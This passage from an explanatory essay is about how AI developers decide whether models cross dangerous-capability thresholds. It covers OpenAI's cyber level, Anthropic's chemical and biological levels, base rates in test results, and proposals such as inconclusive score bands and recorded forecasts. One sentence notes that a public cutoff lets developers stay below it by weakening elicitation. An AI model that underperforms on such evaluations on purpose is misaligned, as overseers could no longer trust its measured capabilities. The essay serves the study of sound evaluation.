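The framework was public, and OpenAI had already used its levels to assess earlier models. But the definition of the Critical level includes no test score and no number for how many systems count as "many". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but an outsider couldn't tell from the definition whether 70% would have been enough. A more precise rule might require working exploits for at least five of 20 fully updated systems chosen in advance. OpenAI (2026) does include a dated log of additions to Astra's system card, the document that reports its evaluations, which makes later changes easy to follow.

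Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

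In July, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 was also below CB-2 and posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. The comparison is sensible, but the doubt about whether Anthropic judged Mythos 5 correctly also applies to Opus 5 and to any later model that Anthropic clears by comparison.

Anthropic also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this decision rested mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. In those sessions, the models failed to provide the strategic judgement, ideas and well-calibrated advice that an expert would. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was from May. The public descriptions of the two levels don't specify what red-teaming result would mean that a model had reached either one.

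### The same result can mean something different later

Even under a precise rule, the same result means something different as more AI systems become dangerous. Suppose evaluators run a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 1,000 systems.

| | 5% of systems are dangerous | 50% of systems are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that the test flags | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| Safe systems that the test flags | 190 of 950 | 100 of 500 |
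| Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | **19%** | **82%** |
| Chance that a cleared system is safe | **99%** | **89%** |

Positive results become more trustworthy and negative results less so. With the same test, the chance that a cleared system is dangerous rises from 0.7% to 11%.

The calculation is easier with odds:

**odds of danger after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio**

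The likelihood ratio is how often dangerous systems get a given result, divided by how often safe ones do. Here it is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 for a positive result and 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 for a negative one. A negative result therefore divides the odds that a system is dangerous by eight, which is less reassuring if those odds started high.

A test can be useless for decisions when dangerous systems are common. Suppose a government considers releasing a dangerous system 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one. It should restrict any system with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being dangerous. When 5% of systems are dangerous, it should restrict those the test flags and allow the rest. When 50% are dangerous, even a system the test clears has an 11% chance of being dangerous, so the government should restrict every system regardless of the result. With these numbers, the test stops affecting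 the decision once about 29% of systems are dangerous.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. As models improve, safe ones score closer to the cutoff, so the test flags more of them by mistake. If safe models' scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by half a standard deviation, a specificity of 80% falls to about 63%. A lower cutoff would catch more dangerous models but cause even more false alarms.

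The same applies to the two-out-of-three rule. About 80% of its reference chemicals were sensitisers in mice. A clear negative result is right only about 54% of the time if a laboratory tests chemicals with that same share of sensitisers, but about 95% of the time if the share is 20%.

Nobody knows what share of AI systems are dangerous, and the share among tested systems depends on who does the testing. A company that fully tests only its strongest models will have a higher share of dangerous systems in its test pool than a regulator that tests everything on the market.

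### Rules and judgement

A mechanical rule gives the same answer whoever applies it. This matters most when a company judges its own product shortly before a launch, because it has a financial reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. Outsiders can also check a rule's accuracy on past cases. Paul Meehl, who co-developed the nomological network, reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 and found that simple formulas nearly always predicted people's behaviour at least as well as clinicians.

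But those formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training, for which researchers had plenty of past cases. AI evaluators know the real-world danger of almost no systems, so they can't derive a good formula from data, and a precise rule could easily measure the wrong thing. A public cutoff also gives developers a score to stay below, perhaps by putting less effort into elicitation.

Evaluators also need judgement when new kinds of evidence appear, such as a prompting method that nobody had thought of when they wrote the rule. Judgement can lead to more caution as well as less. Anthropic considered catastrophic risks low for Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

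Toxicologists build some of their judgement into the rule. One of the three sensitisation tests seemed to miss more sensitisers among chemicals that dissolve readily in fat, so its negative results don't count for those chemicals. AI evaluators could write similar exceptions, such as disregarding a low score if the model refused many of the questions.

### A rule with an expiry date

AI evaluators could combine a fixed rule with limited room for judgement. Suppose they set a danger cutoff of 60% on a hacking test, and a system's score varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. They could treat scores from 54% to 66% as inconclusive. A system whose true average is exactly 60% would score above 66% about 4% of the time, and below 54% equally often. This range accounts only for chance variation, so evaluators who doubt that the test measures the right thing would need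 a wider one.

An inconclusive result needs a default consequence, or a company could treat it as a pass. OpenAI's response to its August finding is a decent precedent, because it tightened security before it knew the final answer. The rule should also set a deadline for settling the matter and name who decides. Experts could raise a system's danger rating based on new evidence, but would need an outside reviewer's agreement to lower it.

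The expiry date deals with the changing share of dangerous systems. Evaluators can't observe that share directly, but they can estimate it from the share that the test flags. For the test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity,

**share dangerous = (share flagged − 0.2) / 0.7**

The 0.2 is the share of safe systems that the test wrongly flags, and the 0.7 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. If the test flags 40% of systems, about 29% are dangerous. That is the level at which a pass was no longer enough for the government in the example. The rule could therefore expire after a year, or sooner if the test flags 40% of recent systems.

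This estimate would be rough. If the test flagged eight of 20 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the share flagged would run from 22% to 61%. The formula also requires the test's sensitivity and specificity, which aren't yet known for tests of dangerous capabilities. A fixed expiry date for the rule is cruder but requires neither. If nobody renews the rule in time, new results should count as inconclusive, so that a developer gains nothing from delay.

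Developers also need to explain what difference a new rule makes. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version of its policy, adopted in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, the new policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. That is understandable when so many tests are saturated, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a verdict changed because of the model or the policy. A developer could assess at least one model under both versions and publish both conclusions.

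Finally, developers could record forecasts before they know the outcomes. Anthropic's "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1 could mean a 10% or a 40% chance of being wrong. The company could give probabilities for events that people can check within a year or so, such as whether an outside team will reach the same conclusion, or whether novices with the model will do at least twice as well in a laboratory trial as novices without it.

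Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it a 40% chance scores 0.36. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Telling good judgement from luck takes many forecasts. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time still has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten forecasts right. Companies could get results sooner by pooling their forecasts, and could start with trials like Active Site's, where researchers learned within months how far off the forecasters had been.
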